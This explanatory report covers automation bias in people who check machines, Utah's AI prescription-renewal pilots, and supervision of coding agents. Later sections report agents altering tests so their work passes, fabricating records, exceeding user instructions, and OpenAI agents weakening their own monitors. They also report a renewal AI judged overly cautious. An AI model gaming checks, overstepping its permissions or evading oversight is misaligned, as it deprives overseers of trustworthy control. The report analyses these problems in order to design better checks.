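In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing practice at one part of a job isn't always harmful, because people may spend the time on something more useful. The loss becomes unsafe if nobody keeps the skills needed when the automation is missing or wrong. They recommend regularly working or running simulations with the AI switched off, and measuring performance separately with and without it. Hospitals could do the same with barcode scanners, preferably in simulation, since switching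 off a working scanner on a real ward would expose patients to errors it might have caught.

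## Experiments on people who check a machine's work

People who can still do a job by hand may stop using that skill while a machine does the job for them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking independently. Researchers divide the resulting errors into two types. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as withholding a safe drug because of a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because no alert appeared, as when a nurse trusts a scanner's approval and doesn't read the label.

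Automation bias is hard to measure in a working hospital because nobody knows which errors the staff would have caught without the machine. In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and decide when the machine gives good advice, bad advice or none.

### Students with faulty prescribing alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested for both kinds of error in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated ordering system. Every case included one drug the patient clearly should not receive. In three cases the system gave no alerts, in three it flagged the dangerous drug, and in three it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one.

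| Alerts | Cases where students missed the dangerous drug | Cases where students withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The instructions warned students that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and told them always to check the built-in drug reference. Most students still made both kinds of error when the alerts were wrong.

The 78 per cent figure may overstate how much harm a silent system does. Whenever the system missed the dangerous drug, it also raised a false alarm about another one, and a student who had just dealt with one apparent problem may have stopped looking for more. A version in which the system stayed silent would have separated the effect of the missing warning from that of the false alarm.

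Even so, the alerts could be wrong quite often and still be worth having. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, the system would have to fail in about 59 per cent of cases before students missed more of the dangerous drugs than they did without alerts. If it failed in 10 per cent of cases, they would miss about 15 per cent of the dangerous drugs, compared with 49 per cent without alerts. But students who saw fewer failures might also check less, which would change the percentages.

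### Pharmacists checking pills with AI

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan tested 30 qualified US pharmacists on a simpler task. The pharmacists compared a photo of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photo of the right drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with advice from an image-recognition model. Half the pharmacists, chosen at random, saw only ticks or crosses for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 predicted probabilities, which indicated how certain the model was.

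The model normally identifies 98.46 per cent of pills correctly. The researchers chose images that lowered this to 79 per cent because the pharmacists would otherwise have seen too few mistakes for the study. The model's advice was right for 82 bottles in 100, because it sometimes misidentified the pill in a wrongly filled bottle but still correctly rejected the bottle.

The table gives the share of correct decisions. The pharmacists checked a different set of bottles when working alone, so the column for working alone has only one figure for correctly filled bottles and one for misfilled ones.

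| Bottle and advice | Bottles per 100 | No AI | Ticks and crosses | Histogram as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fill, AI accepts | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct fill, AI wrongly rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Misfill, AI rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfill, AI wrongly accepts | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Overall, pharmacists were right 91.3 per cent of the time working alone, 94.2 per cent with ticks and crosses, and 93.1 per cent with the histogram. For patients, missed misfills matter more than overall accuracy. In the last two rows combined, pharmacists let through 19 per cent of misfilled bottles working alone, 9 per cent with ticks and crosses, and 5 per cent with the histogram. The AI was wrong about one pill in five, but its help still cut the share of misfills let through by roughly half with ticks and crosses, and by more with the histogram.

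Lester and colleagues conclude that displaying uncertainty protected pharmacists from bad advice to accept a misfill, but the evidence for this is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice, so the 15 people in each group made 30 decisions in total. The percentages correspond to 25 misfills caught with the histogram and 23 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

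The evidence on false alarms is much better, with 240 decisions in each group. When the AI wrongly rejected a correct bottle, pharmacists shown ticks and crosses accepted it 81.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.6 per cent when working alone. Rejecting a correct bottle because the AI did is a commission error, but a mild one, because it usually leads to an unnecessary second look.

Pharmacists with the histogram also decided faster. Their average times ranged from 4.8 to 7.6 seconds depending on the type of bottle and advice, compared with 5.1 to 9.3 seconds for the other AI group. But that group was seven years older on average, which may explain some of the gap. Ticks and crosses alone saved no time compared with working unaided.

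In the same experiment, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, used webcams to track where the pharmacists looked. Between 19 and 26 per cent of their fixations (moments of steady gaze) were on the AI's advice, and they often looked there first. They looked at the photo of the filled bottle no less often than before. When the advice was wrong, they looked at that photo for longer, a median of 1.30 seconds against 0.81. Tsai and colleagues treat this as support for automation bias, but it looks more like evidence against it, since someone who followed the AI blindly would have no reason to look longer.

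The two papers recommend different displays. Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram because it seemed to make pharmacists safer and faster. Tsai and colleagues prefer the plain display because pharmacists with the histogram looked at the pills for longer and may have had too much to take in. The experiment had 15 people per display, which is too few to establish which is better.

### Faulty advice from language models

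Reviewing a prescription takes more judgement than matching two photos. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), Liu, Ding and colleagues gave two junior pharmacists in Shanghai 213 real prescriptions, 62 of which an expert panel had judged inappropriate. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked without help and the other saw a language model's comments. The pharmacists caught 34 of the 62 without the model and 61 with it, and their average time per prescription fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes.

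The model had flagged all 62, so the study can't show whether these two pharmacists would have noticed a bad prescription that the model missed. A pharmacist who accepted every alert without thinking would have caught one more than they did. Liu and colleagues warn that the pharmacists saved time partly by concentrating on flagged prescriptions, and that busy pharmacists may look too little at the rest.

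The pharmacists did use some judgement about the alerts. The model raised 15 false alarms, of which they dismissed ten and accepted five. When the panel looked again at the disputed prescriptions, it decided that three of those five did have a problem. But the panel was no longer blinded by then, so the flags may have influenced the experts too.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in summer 2025. In it, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half were offered unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of participants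 consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half the cases contained errors, the drop in those cases was presumably about twice as large. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone.

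An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, allows that comparison more directly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms.

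### Whether a second nurse catches more errors

People can also rely too much on each other. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain doses, which provides field evidence that the AI experiments lack. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a joint or "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by holding up a syringe and saying, "This is 2 mg of morphine, all right?"

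Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 3,296 of these jointly and 36 independently. The other 231 received an incomplete check or none. Where double-checking was compulsory, it was not significantly associated with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

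This is evidence against joint checks only, because 36 doses are far too few to measure the effect of independent ones. The lead researcher said in Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors* that pharmacists should keep following the advice to check independently until there is more evidence. Joint checks could still have a worthwhile benefit, since the interval for their effect includes a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error.

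Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require it, and errors were less common in those doses (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Independent checking can't explain this, because only 1.7 per cent of the optional checks were independent, according to Patient Safety Solutions. A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have a real doubt, while a compulsory check can become a formality. But the study didn't randomise which doses were double-checked, so the nurses who asked may instead have been more careful to begin with, or less rushed.

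An earlier review found only one randomised trial on real wards. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that double-checking in that trial reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medications, and that the researchers questioned whether so small a reduction mattered clinically. At that rate, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 doses to prevent one error. If each check took 6.4 minutes, the average in the children's hospital, preventing one error would take roughly 124 hours. That much checking may be worthwhile for a drug that can kill, but it is hard to justify for a vitamin tablet.

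Checks can fail even when nurses look at the right thing. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still be corrected when the nurses double-checked the drug, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong without noticing the mistake. Lyell and colleagues describe the same "looking but not seeing" effect in people who check machines, some of whom follow wrong advice after viewing all the information they need to reject it.

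### How many errors escape

The number of errors that escape depends on both the machine and the person checking it:

**escaped errors = tasks × error rate × (1 − share caught)**

Suppose a machine handles 10,000 tasks and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. If the checker catches 80 per cent of those 200 errors, he or she misses 40. A better machine gets only 0.5 per cent wrong, or 50 tasks, but if the checker has come to trust it and catches only 20 per cent of the errors, he or she still misses 40.

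| Illustrative case | Errors in 10,000 tasks | Share caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong 2% of the time | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| Machine wrong 0.5% of the time | 50 | 20% | 40 |

These figures are invented, and no experiment here shows that a fourfold improvement in a machine would reduce checking by that much. But people have caught shares of a machine's errors close to both of the invented ones. The Michigan pharmacists caught 77 to 83 per cent of the few misfills that the AI had accepted, while Lyell's students caught only 22 per cent of the dangerous drugs that the faulty alerts had missed.

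One likely reason for the gap is that the pharmacists could check more easily. They had the reference photo beside the bottle and needed a few seconds to compare them, while the students had to suspect a drug, open the reference and read about it. Lyell and colleagues also suggest that automation bias may depend on how complex it is to verify the machine's work. The two groups also differed in experience, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, a company that has staff review an AI agent's payments should show them the original invoice next to each payment instead of the agent's summary.

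The formula treats all errors alike, so the most harmful ones need a separate calculation. It also leaves out errors that checkers introduce by overruling correct work, as the students did when they withheld safe drugs.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Telling people to be careful seems to do little. Lyell's students had explicit instructions to verify the alerts, and the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training. Other remedies change what the checker sees, when they see it or how much work they have.

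*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. As a warning about uncertainty, half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

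The traffic light was based on the average of three language models from different families rather than on ChatGPT's own confidence, so the doctors were in effect getting a second opinion. The researchers had also inserted the errors by hand, so other models had no particular reason to share them. When a model makes a mistake of its own, models with similar training may make it too, and the light could then be green. The same display may therefore achieve less than the 7.6 points in practice.

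Having people decide before they see a machine's advice stops them from simply copying it, but the evidence on whether they then make better decisions is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the advice came afterwards, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it from the start. The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds, so they tended to reject good advice as well as bad. Whether deciding first is worthwhile depends on whether the person or the machine is right more often.

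Deciding before seeing the machine's answer doesn't fully protect people from its errors either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors gave their own diagnosis and then saw a language model's answer. When that answer was misleading, their second diagnosis was often no better than the first, and sometimes worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The estimates are too imprecise to tell how large the effect was.

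In their own experiment, Kim and colleagues had 50 pharmacists use two versions of the pill-checking AI. One showed its advice throughout, while the other let the pharmacist decide first and showed advice only if it disagreed. When the second version challenged a correct decision to accept a bottle, trust fell by about 18 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 16 when the advice had been visible throughout. The paper reports trust rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show which version let fewer misfills through. An AI that responds only when it disagrees also gives no warning when it makes the same mistake as the person.

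Planting known errors is the most direct way to measure what share of them people catch. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, hid mistakes in an exercise on giving drugs. 55 per cent of participants noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form, and the same share noticed a documented allergy. The median participant performed one of the seven items on the double-check list. These results show where a hospital's checks are weak, but not that planting errors makes staff more careful afterwards.

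A manager would also need to plant a fair number of errors. If a checker catches eight planted errors out of ten, the checker's true catch rate could plausibly be from 44 to 97 per cent. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent. The planted errors must resemble the machine's real ones, and somebody has to remove any that the checker misses before they reach a patient or a bank.

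Neither interruptions nor more complex cases made a significant difference to automation bias in Lyell's experiment, so it doesn't show that reducing workload would help. But the extra work may have been too light to have an effect. Even without alerts, students did about as well on cases with eight drugs as on those with three, so the longer cases apparently weren't much harder. One interruption per case is also mild compared with a busy ward.

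On real wards, workload does seem to affect whether nurses carry out a check. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped double checks because they had too much work, were interrupted or had no free colleague to help. Reminders, training and barcode-based audits increased the number of checks in some studies, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. More checks also don't guarantee fewer errors, as the children's hospital shows. Lighter workloads would probably help most where staff are skipping checks that work, and least where the check is a formality.

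### Rare errors and long shifts

The main difference between the laboratory and a pharmacy is how often something is wrong. In the Michigan experiment, 24 of every 100 bottles were misfilled, and the median session lasted 59 minutes. A pharmacist at work checks bottles for whole shifts and finds nearly all of them correct.

In the experiment, the AI wrongly accepted a misfilled bottle twice in 100 bottles. If 1 per cent of bottles in a pharmacy were misfilled and the AI, at its normal accuracy, wrongly accepted 1.54 per cent of those, the pharmacist would see such a bottle about once in 6,500 prescriptions. That is roughly once every five weeks at the average US community pharmacy, which dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, according to figures that Lester and colleagues cite.

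Pharmacists would probably catch a smaller share of errors that rare. Attention tends to decline during long, repetitive tasks, and weeks of correct advice give people little reason to keep looking. The experiment also asked the pharmacists to rate their trust in the AI after every bottle it had helped with, which must have reminded them that it could be wrong. However, Kim and colleagues point out that a mistake by a very accurate system may be more surprising and stand out more. Pharmacists may also check more carefully in a real pharmacy, where a patient's safety depends on the answer. None of these experiments followed people through full shifts with realistic error rates, so the size of the difference is unknown and its direction is an inference.

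Alerts are also less informative when errors are rare. In the Shanghai study, 29 per cent of prescriptions had a problem, and about 80 per cent of the model's alerts were correct. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5 per cent of prescriptions had a problem, about 35 per cent of the same model's alerts would be correct. At 1 per cent, the figure would be about 9 per cent. A pharmacist who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alert, even if it is correct.

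Reports from practice don't yet show how often errors get past both the AI and the pharmacist. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a 2026 review of AI in pharmacy, found that 265 of 1,733 papers discussed risks to patients, and that these papers dealt with potential harms rather than actual ones. Few recorded harms could mean that the tools are safe, that pharmacies haven't used them for long, or that nobody has noticed the errors that got through. A pharmacy could find out more by having someone recheck a random sample of the bottles that both the AI and the pharmacist had accepted, without telling that person what either had decided. The sample would have to be large because such errors are rare. If one accepted bottle in 1,000 were wrong, the reviewer would need to recheck about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

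## Field evidence from AI agents doing routine professional work

Since January 2026, doctors in Utah have been checking an AI system that renews prescriptions for real patients. The system is much closer to an AI agent than a drug cabinet is, because it makes the decision itself instead of enforcing one that a pharmacist has already made. The doctors' reviews are an early example of people checking a machine's work outside an experiment.

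### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules so that a company can test an AI product. The first medical use it authorised was prescription renewal by Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and a network of doctors who see patients by video. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs.

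The agreement lists 192 drugs. Most are common treatments for long-term conditions, such as statins and blood pressure tablets, but the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which could cause serious bleeding if renewed by mistake. One of Doctronic's founders said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company left out all injectable drugs for safety.

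Suppose a patient is running out of apixaban. The patient proves who they are and uploads a photo of the bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the photo, then searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, in case a doctor has since changed the dose. It asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal, and the pharmacist can see that the prescription came from an AI. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, the request goes to a doctor. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

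Under the original plan, a doctor would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it was sent. Doctors would then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The state later tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next stage, and the office must approve the move. This is an improvement because 250 renewals counted together might include 200 for statins and blood pressure tablets and only five for blood thinners. The overall result would then show almost nothing about the drugs most likely to cause harm. Totals were misleading in the same way at the US pharmacy where some staff scanned one dose per batch.

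### What the doctors' reviews found

Fierce Healthcare reported results from the pilot's first five months, when a doctor still reviewed every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate. For 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

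| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal and the first doctor agrees | 66 |
| AI recommends renewal and only the second doctor agrees | 4 |
| AI recommends renewal and neither doctor agrees | 2 |
| AI passes the request to a doctor | 28 |

The 97 per cent agreement rate counts the AI as right if either the first or the second doctor agreed with it. Second doctors looked only at cases where the first had doubts, so their opinions could raise the rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed some of the 66 approved renewals, they would presumably have questioned a few.

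The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the doctors judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered, so the doctors and the AI could make the same mistake. If a patient forgot to mention a new over-the-counter painkiller and the AI didn't follow up, both the AI and the doctor would probably approve the apixaban renewal. The scanner in Pennsylvania that approved lamivudine had the same weakness.

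The Surescripts search helps because it is a separate source, but it would not show the painkiller or a recent fall in kidney function. In May 2026, the state considered whether to let the AI work only when it has access to the patient's health record, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The slides list better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

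The reviewing doctors also worked with Doctronic, and any who saw the AI's recommendation first may have been more likely to agree with it. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. This is partly because doctors had to authorise every prescription, so the record can't show how safe the AI would be without them. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

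The AI may also be too cautious. Doctors agreed with 69 per cent of its decisions to pass a case on for medical reasons and called the other 31 per cent overly cautious. The state's slides describe this excess caution as good. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

A patient who is referred unnecessarily may run out of tablets while waiting for a doctor. But a system that refers fewer easy cases will probably refer fewer difficult ones too, and it could approve more renewals that neither doctor would. At present a doctor stops those before they reach the pharmacy. In the final stage, when doctors review only a small sample afterwards, most of these renewals would reach the patient.

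### The medical bodies' objections

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal, that the AI had to do a full assessment, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This is a good answer about the first stage, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later stages, when a prescription can reach the pharmacy before any doctor has seen it.

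Doctronic gives a better reply in its proposal to the state. It argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so an AI that asks about side effects and new medicines may be more thorough than usual practice. Both Doctronic and the board may be right, since the board was describing how renewals should be done, not how they often are. The published results don't show whether the AI does better than ordinary clinics because they include no error rate for clinic renewals. The state could measure that rate by randomly assigning requests to the AI or a clinic and having outside doctors review both sets without knowing which was which.

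In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe. It argued that agreement rates alone can't establish safety and that an evaluation should also look for clinically important problems the AI misses. This seems right, because much of the doctors' information came from the AI. The college also warned of automation bias and asked who would be liable for harm.

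The state has covered liability fairly completely. A licensed doctor's name is on every prescription, the company must have insurance or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue. The more recent Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), with a company called Nolla Health, also forbids terms of service that limit the company's liability for medical harm. The state did agree not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), but that protects the company only from state discipline, not from lawsuits. None of these measures adds a check on the renewals, though, because a doctor can't catch a mistake in a renewal without seeing it, even if the doctor's name is on it.

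### Acne treatment and stricter terms

Newer pilots have numerical targets. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, must agree with doctors on more than 98 per cent of its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's early agreement rate, whether counted as 91 or 97 per cent, would have missed the first target, although the two pilots cover different drugs and may measure agreement differently.

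Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further than renewals because its AI can start a treatment. Adults with mild to moderate acne upload photos of their face, and the AI assesses the skin and recommends a prescription. It can choose only low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The system must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne is severe. Patients check in weekly, and those who don't improve see a clinician.

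For the first 100 patients, the state requires two doctors to approve each prescription independently before it goes to the pharmacy, which is stricter than Doctronic's use of a single reviewer. To move past this stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95 per cent of the time and block every case that it should.

Accounts of the later stages differ. Bruce (2026) writes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that doctors will review prescriptions after the fact up to the 500th patient, then check weekly samples. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the second stage will cover roughly 500 further patients. The state's page lists a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent for the last stage. Whichever is right, doctors will eventually see only a fraction of the prescriptions.

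Most of the evidence for Nolla's AI still comes from before the launch, when the company tested it on more than 10,000 cases, according to Fadul. Members of the licensing board helped develop this pilot, but not Doctronic's.

If a serious adverse event or critical system failure occurs, the terms also require the company to tell regulators within 24 hours and return to having a doctor review every prescription. This rule is sensible but could be hard to follow, because if doctors have been reviewing a tenth of the prescriptions, the company suddenly needs ten times as much of their time. Ascension's hospitals had a similar problem when their computers failed and every dose took longer. A company that can't find enough doctors would have to turn patients away, so it should decide in advance which patients can safely wait, since a delay is less risky for acne treatment than for blood thinners.

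These questions will soon apply to more than a few companies. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that in October Utah approved three health pilots that could eventually run without human review. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

### How people supervise software agents

Software developers have had more practice than doctors at supervising agents. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default it asks for permission before actions that could change something. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93 per cent of these requests.

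An approval rate of 93 per cent doesn't show whether people are reading the requests. Users who correctly rejected every bad action could produce that rate, but so could users who clicked "approve" without looking and rejected a few requests at random. Doctors in Utah agreed with a similar share of the AI's recommended renewals, but they had to assess a patient's case each time, while a developer may see dozens of small requests in an afternoon.

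Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

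The increase in interruptions suggests that experienced users were still paying attention, but had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. This is probably a better use of their attention when mistakes are easy to undo, as they often are in software. It would be a poor way to supervise payments, because an interruption after the money has been sent comes too late.

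The comparison has two weaknesses. People who reach 750 sessions are probably not typical of those who start, since users who got poor results may have given up. Also, someone who has stopped approving individual steps has to interrupt the agent to correct actions that a new user would have rejected when asked for approval, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean more mistakes caught. The figures are Anthropic's own, from early 2026, and the agents have improved since.

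Anthropic responded by introducing a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites an agent can reach, so that the agent can work freely within those limits and ask for permission less often. This resembles Vanderbilt's decision to take vecuronium off its override list, because both remove a dangerous option instead of relying on someone to notice a warning.

The company then added "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews risky actions and blocks those that go beyond what the user asked for. The reviewing model is given the user's instructions and the proposed action but not the agent's explanation, so the explanation can't influence its decision. An independent double check by a second nurse has the same purpose. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. That is much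 better than no check, but it is unclear whether it is better than a person who approves 93 per cent of requests, because nobody has measured how many of the 52 actions users would have stopped.

### Going past a check and being the check

A developer who has seen an agent make the same harmless request 50 times will probably approve the 51st out of habit, without reading it, much as a nurse may dismiss an override warning that appears every time. The remedy from dispensing also applies here, which is to ask less often and make each question specific to the risk.

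But a nurse who overrides the machine bypasses a check, whereas a supervisor who approves an agent's action is performing one. After an override, other checks may remain, such as the bedside scan and the pharmacist's later review. If the supervisor approves by habit, there may be nothing else to stop the agent's mistake from reaching the client.

Overrides are exceptions, so a hospital can pull them from its log and ask about each one. A manager can't use a log of approvals this way, because approval is the normal outcome. A hospital may reasonably want fewer overrides, but a company can't sensibly aim for fewer approvals, because a supervisor could meet that target by rejecting good work.

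Agents also work faster than nurses, and can prepare hundreds of payments in the minutes it takes to prepare one patient's dose. If one person has to approve all the payments, the queue creates pressure to approve them without reading them, much as the number of patients per nurse was linked to skipped scans in the Dutch hospitals. A company can relieve this pressure by approving low-risk actions automatically, just as an open cabinet drawer is acceptable for vitamin tablets but not for morphine.

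### Shortcuts by the agent itself

In hospitals with automated drug cabinets, only people used workarounds. An AI agent can take shortcuts too, especially if it can pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to confirm.

Some of these shortcuts resemble the way nurses copied wristband barcodes and stuck them on their carts. A coding agent whose program fails a test can change the test so that the program passes. An agent that can't pay an invoice without a delivery record might create the record itself.

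Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI systems, published rates of such cheating in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). It ran agents through 25 scenarios and found large differences between models:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
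| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates come from test scenarios, so they don't show how often an agent would cheat when processing ordinary invoices, where it may seldom have a reason to. The choice of model still matters a great deal, since the worst model in the table cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Shortcuts also happen outside tests. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its own agents had misbehaved, some by weakening the systems that monitored them.

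Koppel and colleagues recommended a written policy for what nurses should do when a scan is impossible. An agent likewise needs an acceptable way to stop. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's agreements require companies to treat a referral to a doctor as the tool working correctly. Similarly, a company could let its agent return an invoice marked "no delivery record found" and not count that as a failure when measuring the agent's performance.

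Removing obstacles is unlikely to be enough, though. Most nurses who skipped a scan were trying to get a patient the right medicine, and many stopped to think when an alert showed the wrong patient. An agent that takes a shortcut may not have a similar purpose. It is safer to keep the check outside the agent's control, by having the system that pays invoices read warehouse delivery records that the agent has no permission to create or edit.

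### The same mistake in many places

When a nurse misreads a label, one patient gets the wrong drug. A wrongly stocked compartment can affect every patient whose nurse takes a drug from it. An AI model that makes an error about a particular combination of drugs could affect every patient who takes that combination, at every clinic that uses the model.

Suppose 100 clinics renew prescriptions, and the doctors at each have a 1 per cent chance of overlooking a certain drug interaction. If the clinics decide separately, one will miss it on average. If they all use one AI model with the same 1 per cent chance of error, the average is still one, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no clinic misses it and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 do.

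Such an error can also be hard to notice unless someone collects the cases from different clinics in one place, because each clinic may see only one or two and put them down to bad luck. Utah's office receives monthly reports from each company, so it could spot a pattern within the state, but a clinic elsewhere that used the same model would benefit only if the office or the company passed the warning on.

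Doctronic's proposal includes a second language model that reviews all patient interactions, but this model will help less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Doctors and pharmacists also make many mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one.

A large advantage of a shared model is that the developer can correct it everywhere at once, whereas hospitals had to switch on the five-letter drug search one by one.

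### When an update changes the behaviour

Correcting a model everywhere is also risky, because an update that fixes one error may introduce another. Updates to cabinet software are usually easier to describe. When Omnicell added its five-letter search, for example, a hospital could find out what the setting did and test it. An update to an AI model can change decisions that nobody meant to change, and those changes won't appear in a list of settings.

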